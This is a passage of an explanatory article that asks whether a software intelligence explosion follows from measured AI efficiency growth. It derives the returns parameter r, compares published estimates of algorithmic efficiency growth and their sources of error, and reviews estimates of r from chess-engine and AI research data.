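# Does the Case for a Software Intelligence Explosion Survive Error in Measured Efficiency Growth?

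## What is the returns parameter r, and why does the value one matter?

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, on a fixed stock of computer chips. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord traces the wider idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could design its own successors. Good's argument covers both hardware and software, but recent work concentrates on software because each round of improvement takes less time. Better chips take years to design and manufacture, while a company can put an improved AI system to work on the next improvement almost at once, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers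 an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

Researchers disagree about whether such a loop would speed up or slow down. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill of the research institute Epoch AI imagine a million AI systems, each better than the best human AI researcher, all working on AI, and ask how much faster progress would go. A workforce of that size would presumably speed up progress at first, and the dispute is mostly about what happens next. Each software improvement lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which speeds up progress, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find, which slows progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the accelerating outcome "foom" and the slowing one "fizzle", terms it takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The returns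 parameter r compares the two effects, which balance when r equals one.

### Software, efficiency and research input

"Software" has a broad meaning in this debate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses the word for everything in an AI system except the hardware: the neural network's architecture, the training method, the data, and the scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through a task in stages).

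Software efficiency is how much AI performance a unit of computing power yields with the algorithms and data available at a given time. If a job that needed 1,000 chips last year can be done equally well with 500 of the same chips this year, software efficiency has doubled. Research input is the effort that produces such improvements. Researchers measure it by counting people or papers, or by combining labour with computing power.

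New abilities fit awkwardly into this scheme, since a model that can do something no earlier model could do has not simply become more efficient. Forethought's convention is to count a gain in capability as one doubling of software if it adds as much to the total cognitive output of AI systems as running twice as many copies would. This keeps the algebra simple but is hard to apply to real systems, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a single measure should trade gains in capability against gains in efficiency.

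### A model with papers in it

Eth and Davidson start with a toy version of the loop. One AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, because the easy ideas have gone. Two systems need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, and four systems need four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the number needed keeps rising by half each time. Two systems write three papers in a month and a half. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the last, and the whole infinite series of doublings fits into eight months.

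Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The workforce doubles with every doubling of efficiency, so the outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as many papers as the one before.

### The law of motion

Economists have a standard equation for this balance. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy, and as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho recount in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. With software in mind it reads:

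(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) E^λ

A is software efficiency and t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises, and dividing it by A gives the proportional growth rate. E is the research input at a given moment. The constant θ sets the scale and depends on the units chosen for A and E.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If research input doubles overnight, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^λ. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubles the growth rate if λ is one, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is one half, because researchers working at the same time repeat each other's work and get in each other's way.

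The exponent β (beta) is the difficulty parameter. Each time efficiency doubles, an unchanged research effort produces growth that is slower by a factor of 2^β. There is good reason to think β is above zero, because some gains can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

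The returns parameter is the ratio of the two exponents:

r = λ/β

It has a meaning in plain words, too: r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. To see why, rearrange the law of motion and add up both sides over time, which gives

A^β = A₀^β + βθ ∫ E^λ dt

where A₀ is efficiency at the start. Take λ equal to one. The integral is then just all the research done so far, and once the starting term has become small, doubling that total doubles A^β. Efficiency itself therefore doubles 1/β times, which is r. For other values of λ the integral adds up research net of duplication. If input grows at a steady rate, a doubling of cumulative input multiplies the integral by 2^λ, and efficiency doubles λ/β times.

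The law makes the strong assumption that a doubling of effort produces the same number of doublings of efficiency late in the process as early on. Forethought defends this partly by theory and partly by analogy. For decades, the cost of transistors and of solar panels fell by a roughly fixed proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. Economic growth stayed about constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Eth and Davidson concede that most of this evidence is indirect, and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis. Chan and colleagues also worry that economists have checked these models against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the growth the models are now used to describe.

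### Why the threshold is one

Now let AI systems do all the research. On fixed hardware the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, so

E = cA

where c stands for the fixed stock of computing power. This step leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it takes for granted that a doubling of efficiency means a doubling of the effective workforce. Putting cA in place of E gives

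(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) (cA)^λ = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Since θ and c are constants, only A changes on the right-hand side, so the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as efficiency rises. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises, and each gain makes the next one come faster. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant and efficiency grows exponentially. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls, though in the model efficiency still climbs without an upper bound. Because β is positive, λ is greater than β exactly when r is greater than one.

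In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, each one percent increase in cumulative research, net of duplication, changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent. The acceleration therefore depends on how far r is from one, and a modest error in r can produce a much larger percentage error in that distance. If r is 1.1 and an analyst estimates it at 1.2, the estimate is about 9% too high, but the predicted acceleration per unit of research is twice the true value.

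The threshold of one applies when hardware is fixed and only software feeds back into research. Erdil and colleagues model an economy where output also pays for more capital, and capital is the research input. Growth in that model runs away when r + α exceeds one, where α is the exponent that governs how much capital adds to output. Growth could therefore accelerate with r below one if AI systems also helped to pay for and build more chips.

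### Doubling times at r = 0.7 and r = 3

Eth and Davidson illustrate how much it matters whether r is above or below one with an example in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month, a figure chosen only for illustration. That is much faster than the roughly six months they estimate for human-led research, because the automated workforce would be so large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems needed about as much computing power as present ones.

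If r = 0.7, one doubling of efficiency needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, doublings of cumulative research, so the total of all research ever done has to grow by a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.69. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 2.69 times as much research as the one before. The workforce only doubles in the meantime, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last (2.69/2 ≈ 1.35).

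If r = 3 instead, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Dividing that by 2 gives 0.63, so each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. In general, the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one is 2^(1/r − 1), which equals 1 when r = 1.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
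| 3rd | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| 4th | 74 days | 30 days | 7.6 days |
| 5th | 100 days | 30 days | 4.8 days |

At r = 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, then more slowly after that. At r = 3, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is about 2.7 months.

Progress can still be fast when r is below one. Forethought also considers a first doubling of three days with r at 0.9. That is a fizzle by definition, but it would produce about 30 doublings in the first year, or roughly five years of progress at the rate the authors estimate for 2025. The pace also changes gradually as r crosses one. At r = 1.05 the eleventh doubling takes 72% as long as the first, and at r = 0.95 it takes 144% as long. By then software has improved a thousandfold in both cases, and the pace differs by a factor of two. The difference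 becomes very large only if the process continues for much longer.

The example ignores duplication by setting λ to 1. For other values of λ, the ratio of successive doubling times is 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). A smaller λ moves this ratio closer to 1, which makes both explosions and fizzles milder, but r alone determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### Infinity in finite time

When r is above one, the model does something that no physical system can do. Infinitely many doublings, each shorter than the last by the same proportion, take a finite total time, so efficiency reaches infinity on a definite date. If g is the growth rate at the start, that date arrives after a time of

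1/((λ − β) g)

With λ − β at 0.5 and an initial growth rate of 100% a year, for instance, the model blows up after two years.

Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects this to happen. The usual view is that the equation may fit well over some stretch of the process and must fail somewhere before the critical date. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is a different quantity from λ/β but crosses one at the same point.)

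Much of the trouble comes from modelling the loop as a continuous process, in which each improvement feeds back into research instantly. In practice, a person or system has to find the improvement, build it into a new model and put that model to work. Ord calls the length of one trip around this loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, and because each adds a finite amount, the total stays finite however large the gains become. Reaching infinity would require the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Trips lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would meet that condition, but trips lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not, because their sum grows without limit. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and although there are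 ways to shorten or avoid them, a minimum above zero seems a safe assumption.

This weakens the idea of an explosion less than it may seem to, because growth can keep accelerating for a long time without heading for infinity on any date. In Ord's example, a system grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the system would overtake every exponential curve but still be finite at every moment. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while the loop gets shorter, settle into a very fast but steady exponential once the loop can shrink no further, and finally plateau.

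The plateau comes from limits on software itself. Signals cross a chip at a finite speed. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, as Forethought notes, so there is a best one, and r has to fall as software gets close to it. An r above one describes acceleration over some range of progress, but nothing in the model determines how wide that range is. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which simulates such explosions, its author calls the estimates of the limits on software "especially speculative".

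### Getting r from past growth

The parameter r is useful even before research is automated because the law of motion also applies to human researchers. If r describes how effort turns into better software, it should be possible to estimate it from the record of human research and then use the same value to model automated research.

The quickest way to extract it needs only two numbers. Suppose that efficiency and research input have both been growing at steady rates, g_A for efficiency and g_E for input. The left side of the law of motion is then constant, so θ A^(−β) E^λ must be constant as well. A rises at the rate g_A, which pulls that product down at the rate βg_A. E rises at the rate g_E, which pushes it up at the rate λg_E. For the product to stay put, the two have to cancel:

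λ g_E = β g_A

and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A/g_E

The returns parameter r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency has grown faster than research input, r is above one.

Suppose, for illustration, that research input doubles every 12 months. If software efficiency doubles every 9 months, r is 12/9, or 1.33, and the model predicts an explosion. If efficiency really doubles every 15 months, r is 12/15, or 0.8, and the model predicts a fizzle. The two cases differ only in the estimate of how fast software has been improving. An estimate of efficiency growth that is 30% too high makes r 30% too high, and no later step cancels the error.

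Erdil and colleagues describe the ratio as good enough for rough work, but warn that it can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more, particularly when λ is small or growth has not been steady. For most of the areas of software they studied, their more elaborate method relies on the same estimate of efficiency growth as the simple division, because that single growth rate was their only figure for output. Analysts infer this rate from how much computing power different models needed to reach similar results, and their estimates for AI differ widely.

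## How fast is AI software becoming more efficient, and how far do estimates differ?

Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.6 times to about 60 times a year. Most concern training efficiency, which is how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. Fewer concern runtime efficiency, which is how much computing power it takes to run a model at that level. Runtime efficiency determines the size of an automated workforce, but training efficiency has a much longer record, and analysts often use it as a stand-in.

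### Doubling times, multiples and logarithmic rates

Researchers report efficiency growth in three forms. The efficiency doubling time is the time it takes to halve the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. If that takes T months, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^(12/T) per year. The logarithmic rate, which is used to calculate r, is 12 × ln 2 / T per year.

| Doubling time | Yearly multiple | Logarithmic rate per year |
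|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 2.77 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.66 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 1.04 |
| 14 months | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 0.52 |

Yearly multiples make disagreements look bigger than they are for this purpose. A multiple of 16 is nearly six times a multiple of 2.8, but its logarithmic growth rate is only 2.7 times as high.

### Lines on a graph and fitted equations

The most direct method is to fix a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least computing power at each date, and draw a line through those models. The slope gives the growth rate. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in a February 2026 newsletter called *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It needs no theory of how performance depends on computing power. It assumes that analysts know how much computing power went into each model (for commercial models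 they often don't), that a given score means the same thing in 2023 as in 2025, and that the first model on the line was reasonably efficient for its day.

Trend lines fitted to only a handful of models can give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the computing power to train. A trend based on these two models would show efficiency growing fivefold every month, or about 240-million-fold a year.

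The alternative is to fit one equation to many models at once. Analysts start from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a language model's errors shrink as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and training text:

L = L₀ + P/N^a + Q/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants. To model software improving over time, the analyst replaces N with N e^(nt) and D with D e^(dt), where t is the date. A later model then performs like an earlier one with more parameters and more training data. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, efficiency grows at the logarithmic rate n + d.

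This method can use models that never reached the same score, so it has far more data. But it assumes that n and d stay constant, that every developer has equally good software on any date, and that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing power in small models as in large ones.

### From image recognition to language models

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early measurement in 2020, using the fixed-performance method. They re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much computing power each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012 at labelling photographs from the ImageNet collection. The requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months, which *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency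 Doublings* (2026) still plots as the historical rate.

In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted an equation to models tested on the same image collection and found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Their central estimate is almost twice as fast as OpenAI's, but the interval is so wide that the two results don't conflict. The targets also differ, because the OpenAI researchers held performance at the 2012 standard. The compute needed to match that old and fairly easy standard might not fall as fast as the compute needed to match a recent one.

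Ho and colleagues then applied the equation method to language models. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text and could use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and kept one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. It gives a doubling time for efficiency of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or growth of about 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.4). Versions in which the exponents a and b could change did nearly as well, so the data do not show whether software improves as steadily and uniformly as the chosen equation assumes.

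This study is the source of the common claim that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a study from 2024 for its rate of algorithmic progress. The published interval is probably too narrow. Ho reports in the Epoch AI newsletter that a later calculation with updated data did not change the central estimate but widened the 95% interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year, which means a doubling time of two to about twenty months.

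### Benchmark indices

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, tend to become too easy within a year or two, so no single one can show a long trend for recent models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) address this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They can then use overlapping results to compare models that were never tested on the same questions.

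To get from capability to efficiency, they write

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is the computing power used in training, and b stands for the quality of the software. Developers sometimes train a family of models of different sizes with the same methods and data. Within such a family b is constant, so the family reveals k. If b then rises by Δb in a year among leading models, the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, efficiency grows about 6 times a year.

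The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20, which implies that efficiency multiplies by 4 each year, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a yearly factor of 20. Including each family's confidence interval widens the range of yearly factors to between 1 and 50. Ho and Denain's team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

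Other defensible choices change the central estimate too. Estimating k from all the models at once lowers the estimate to 2.7 or 3.5 times a year, depending on which models count as the frontier. Following the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raises it to 9, and an ordinary regression gives 20. The team also drew ten lines directly through models of similar capability, which gave rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of 10. A separate 2025 statistical estimate by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker is about 3.6 times a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37.

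The highest estimates come from fitting trend lines alone. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, and fitted a line for each of a series of index scores. The median slope is 16 times a year, and a weighted average is 57, which Scher rounds up to 60. Slopes for individual scores range from 2 to about 30,000, and the lowest rests on two models released five weeks apart. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expected 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

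These figures measure catch-up, meaning how fast the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls. Scher distinguishes this from frontier progress, meaning how much further better software takes the leading developers on a given amount of computing power. Frontier progress is the kind that bears on an intelligence explosion. Scher is unsure which is faster. Followers can train on the output of earlier models and know that the goal is achievable, which suggests that catch-up is faster. If so, 16 to 60 overstates the rate needed to estimate r.

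### Falling prices

Prices are one way to measure runtime efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines price records from April 2024 onwards with the number of tokens (small chunks of text) that each model used on a benchmark. Counting tokens matters because newer models often cost less per token but produce many more tokens. Among the models that offered the best performance for their cost, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

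Some of that fall reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To reduce the effect of competition, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, leaving sellers little room for a markup. They then divided the rate for these models by the yearly fall in hardware costs, which left a fall of about 3 times a year. The estimate is 3.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (90% interval: 1.5 to 6.8), and 3.3 on a set of competition mathematics problems (1.4 to 7.9). They had too few open models to produce a figure for software engineering.

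Neither adjustment removes the savings developers get by using extra computing power to train a small model so that it costs less to run. The price of a given score then falls, but partly because they have moved the cost from running the model to training it.

### Retraining old designs

Experiments avoid some of the trouble with historical records. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new designs afresh and compared how much computing power each needed. They started from the LSTM, the standard kind of language network before the transformer replaced it in 2017. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2023, they account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or a factor of about 2.1 each year. Most of that gain appears only at large scale. The rate estimated by Ho and colleagues compounds to a 22,000-fold gain over the same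 period. Better data, improvements in how software splits text into tokens, and many small innovations outside the experiments could explain the difference.

Ho points out in the Epoch AI newsletter that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 arithmetic operations, while the conclusions extend to models trained with 10^22 or more. A small error in the estimate of how quickly LSTMs improve with size would grow a great deal over such a long extrapolation.

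*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a later experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, tested data as well as design. They trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. From the 2019 recipe and dataset to those of 2025, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, with a range of 1.49 to 1.65, or about 15 times over six years.

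The range is narrow because it covers little besides noise in the runs. Patel and Han list several reasons why their figure is below 3. They used models too small to benefit from some innovations, tested them on fairly easy questions, and left out synthetic data (text that other models write for training). They also studied only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Many of the recent gains have come from later training, such as training in step-by-step reasoning.

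### The current range

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho presents this as a judgement that could easily change. One comparison supports the lower part of the interval. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge after about the same amount of training computation, which implies growth of 2- to 5-fold a year.

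| Source and type of evidence | Period | Yearly multiple | Stated range | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models retrained | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 0.45 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retraining with extrapolation | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | none | 0.74 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted scaling law | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 | 0.99 |
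| *The Price of Progress*, running costs | 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 | 1.17 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 1.77 |
| Epoch AI newsletter, Ho's judgement | early 2026 | 10 | 2–50 | 2.30 |
| MIRI, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16–57 | 2–200 | 2.8–4.1 |

Some of the stated ranges are 90% or 95% confidence intervals and others are personal judgements, so they are not strictly comparable. The range in the last row is for Scher's overall expectation of 20 times a year. Estimates based on leading language models since 2023 mostly fall between 3 and 16 times a year, which means a doubling time of roughly three to seven and a half months. Rates as low as 2 times a year and as high as 50 times a year are hard to exclude.

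Some of the best-known estimates agree closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three. Ho and colleagues' estimate, a doubling every 8 months, covers pretraining up to 2023. The estimate from falling prices, 3 times a year or a doubling every 7½ months, covers the cost of running models after 2024. The third is a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of about 4 times a year, or a doubling every 6 months. These figures could agree even if growth in training efficiency had sped up considerably since 2023.

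### Tracing the "order of magnitude"

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the efficiency growth rate as the input on which existing estimates disagree most, by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli uses four estimates, expressed as logarithmic rates per year: 1.17 from prices on GPQA Diamond, 0.99 from Ho and colleagues' language models, 0.92 from Erdil and Besiroglu's image classifiers, and 0.09 from the retraining experiments with LSTMs and transformers.

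Three of the four rates are within 30% of one another, so the order-of-magnitude difference comes entirely from the fourth, 0.09. That figure leaves out most of the progress the experiments found. Tadepalli uses the first version of the retraining paper, which put the total gain at 6,930 times, but counts only the part that does not depend on scale, about 2.6 times over eleven years. The total gain would give a rate of 0.80, or 0.74 using the revised total of 3,360 times. If either replaced 0.09, the highest of the four rates would be less than 1.6 times the lowest.

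When hardware is fixed, there may be good reasons to leave out gains that depend on scale. But in that case the tenfold gap comes from a disagreement about what to count, and more precise measurements of the same models would not close it.

Tadepalli's selection also omits the higher estimates. It gives half the weight to the price estimate and a sixth to each of the others, because falling running costs are the closest measure of the runtime efficiency used in the model. The pooled rate is 0.92, or about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02. Ho's best guess of 10 times a year is a rate of 2.30, which is above that range, and the benchmark index, at 1.77, is near the top of it. Estimates of total progress also differ by nearly a factor of ten, from 0.45 in Patel and Han's experiment to about 4 in Scher's weighted average, but Tadepalli's pool includes neither of these.

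The price estimate also has a small problem in how it adjusts for hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43 to remove the hardware gain. Tadepalli describes that gain as about 1.3 times a year. Dividing by 1.3 would raise the estimate from 3.2 to 3.5, a change far smaller than the width of its confidence interval.

### Errors that no interval captures

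A confidence interval describes sampling error, which is how much an estimate would be likely to change if the analyst applied the same method to a different sample of models from the same population. More data of the same kind would reduce this error. The interval does not cover errors caused by mistakes in the method, which may well be larger for efficiency growth.

The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. *The Price of Progress* derives its figure of 3.2 from open-weight models that improved on earlier ones in either price or score. When the researchers included every open-weight model in their data, they got 0.85, with a 90% interval of 0.43 to 1.70, which taken literally means the software became slightly less efficient. They argue that developers also build models for speed or for other abilities, so a model that looks poor on one test is not evidence of slow progress.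 That is a fair defence of the higher figure, but the two intervals barely overlap, and neither accounts for the choice of models.

Scher's estimate drew a similar objection. One reader argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely determined the result because their developers had used a great deal of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 times a year, while the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The reader withdrew the claim but still thought the fall in the average was large for two data points. Such analyses often omit leading commercial models because their developers keep the necessary figures private, and omitting an early model can make the trend line too steep.

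Fitted equations have a related problem, because developers don't all have equally good software. If the developers with the most computing power also have the best methods, an equation will overstate how much extra computing power helps, since some of the improvement came from the methods, and will understate efficiency growth. This may be why the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* falls from 6 to 3.5 or less when k comes from all models instead of from families with the same recipe. Other patterns in the data can make estimates of efficiency growth too high. Whitfill has argued that the growth rate in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study could be as much as nine times too high for reasons of this sort, and in the Epoch AI newsletter Ho, a lead author of that study, calls the criticism potentially devastating.

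The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An eleven-year average that includes this switch is therefore a poor guide to the rate in any particular year.

There are also signs that AI progress has sped up recently. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for other models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that growth in a similar index nearly doubled around April 2024, but its test also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Both indices measure capability, which also rises when developers spend more on computing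 power, so neither proves that efficiency growth sped up. If it did, estimates that stop in 2023 are too low for the present.

Estimates also depend on the benchmark and the score chosen. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. An analyst who tracks the price of near-frontier performance will therefore report much faster progress than one who tracks a level that models passed long ago. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. Ho and Denain's team checked for this by comparing benchmarks that developers advertise with those they don't. Models scored higher on the advertised ones by about two and a half months' worth of progress, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

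The last problem is how to treat gains from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers have gained more from better data than from better algorithms, but sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han's experiment supports this for small models, where better data improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025 and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Software here includes data, so these gains count, but analysts err when they attribute them to new algorithms or overlook what the data cost.

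Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, is the clearest case. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho discusses in the Epoch AI newsletter, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model BERT with 3% of its training computation. Counting only DistilBERT's training gives an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, although nobody could have made DistilBERT without first training BERT. Synthetic data raises the same problem, since a model has to run to generate it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes known distilled models from its main estimate, but developers often don't disclose how they trained a model, and the paper could not determine how much synthetic data recent models had used.

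## What values of r have been estimated from past research?

Most published estimates of r for software lie between about 0.8 and 1.9, and most of their uncertainty ranges include 1. The main estimates come from two studies. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for a chess engine and four other kinds of software in 2024, and Ho and Whitfill applied one of their methods to three areas of AI research, including language models, in 2025. Anson Ho worked on both studies, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

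### Four methods of estimation

The quickest method is the simple ratio of growth rates from the first section, but it can be badly wrong in young fields. It uses the growth of current effort instead of cumulative research, and the two grow at the same rate only if effort has been rising exponentially for a long time. If a ten-year-old project's team has never changed in size, current effort has not grown, so the ratio would be infinite, even though cumulative research doubled between the fifth year and the tenth.

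Linear regression uses more of the record. Taking logarithms of the law of motion gives

log g = log θ − β log A + λ log E

where g is the growth rate of efficiency over a short period. An analyst who knows efficiency and research input at many dates can fit this as a straight-line relationship and read off β and λ. The method breaks down if efficiency ever stands still or falls, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. It also struggles when A and E rise in step, as they usually do. The data then can't show how much extra research speeds up growth and how much harder ideas slow it down. US productivity and the number of US researchers, for example, have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of those data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three uncorrelated observations would. The ratio λ/β can still come out fairly precisely.

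In maximum likelihood estimation, the analyst adds random noise to the law of motion to account for uneven progress, then looks for the values of λ, β and θ that would have made the observed history most probable. Erdil's team allows for steady drift, small fluctuations and occasional large jumps. Of the four methods, this one works best when data are plentiful, but the estimates depend on choosing a suitable kind of noise. It also needs efficiency figures for at least four dates, since the law has three unknown constants and each pair of neighbouring dates supplies only one equation.

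Bayesian inference can work with less data. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown constants before looking at the data, and then gives more weight to the combinations of constants that predict the data well. This always produces an answer, even from a single observation, but with so little data the answer depends heavily on the prior.

### The chess engine Stockfish

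The developers of Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program, keep unusually good records. They measure how much each new version gains in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, and they know how much extra computing time would produce the same gain. Erdil and colleagues used this relationship to convert ratings into efficiency, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling, and obtained 255 measurements of efficiency over roughly a decade. For research input, they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where developers test proposed changes to the engine.

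Maximum likelihood gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so the estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* converts this into a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12. If the model is right and the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 12% chance that the true value of r is above one.

The simple ratio would put r much higher, at about 2.4, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Under the fitted exponents, input growth of 23% a year would eventually support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish improved almost three times as fast, which is possible for a while when a project's cumulative research is still growing quickly from a small base. The 55% average also includes a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

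Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because only Stockfish has a detailed history of both efficiency and research, which lets analysts check whether the model fits. One basic check is to compare it with a model in which λ is zero, so that research input has no effect on progress. For Stockfish, the model with a research effect fits significantly better (p ≈ 0.004). Erdil's team also fitted both models to the first 80% of the record and compared their predictions for the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model in which research matters, which the team regards as only a slight advantage.

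The chess data also measure runtime efficiency, which the model of the loop requires. Epoch AI therefore treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion, as long as AI research resembles work on chess engines.

That condition is demanding. Stockfish is a single program with a narrow goal, and Fishtest measures effort by the number of experiments rather than the number of people. The 0.83 estimate therefore describes what happened when developers ran more tests, which a growing number of automated researchers might not be able to do on a fixed set of chips. Cause and effect may also run in both directions, because people may put more work into an engine that seems to be improving fast. Erdil's team did not find a way to correct for this, and it could bias the estimate up or down.

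### Estimates from a single growth rate

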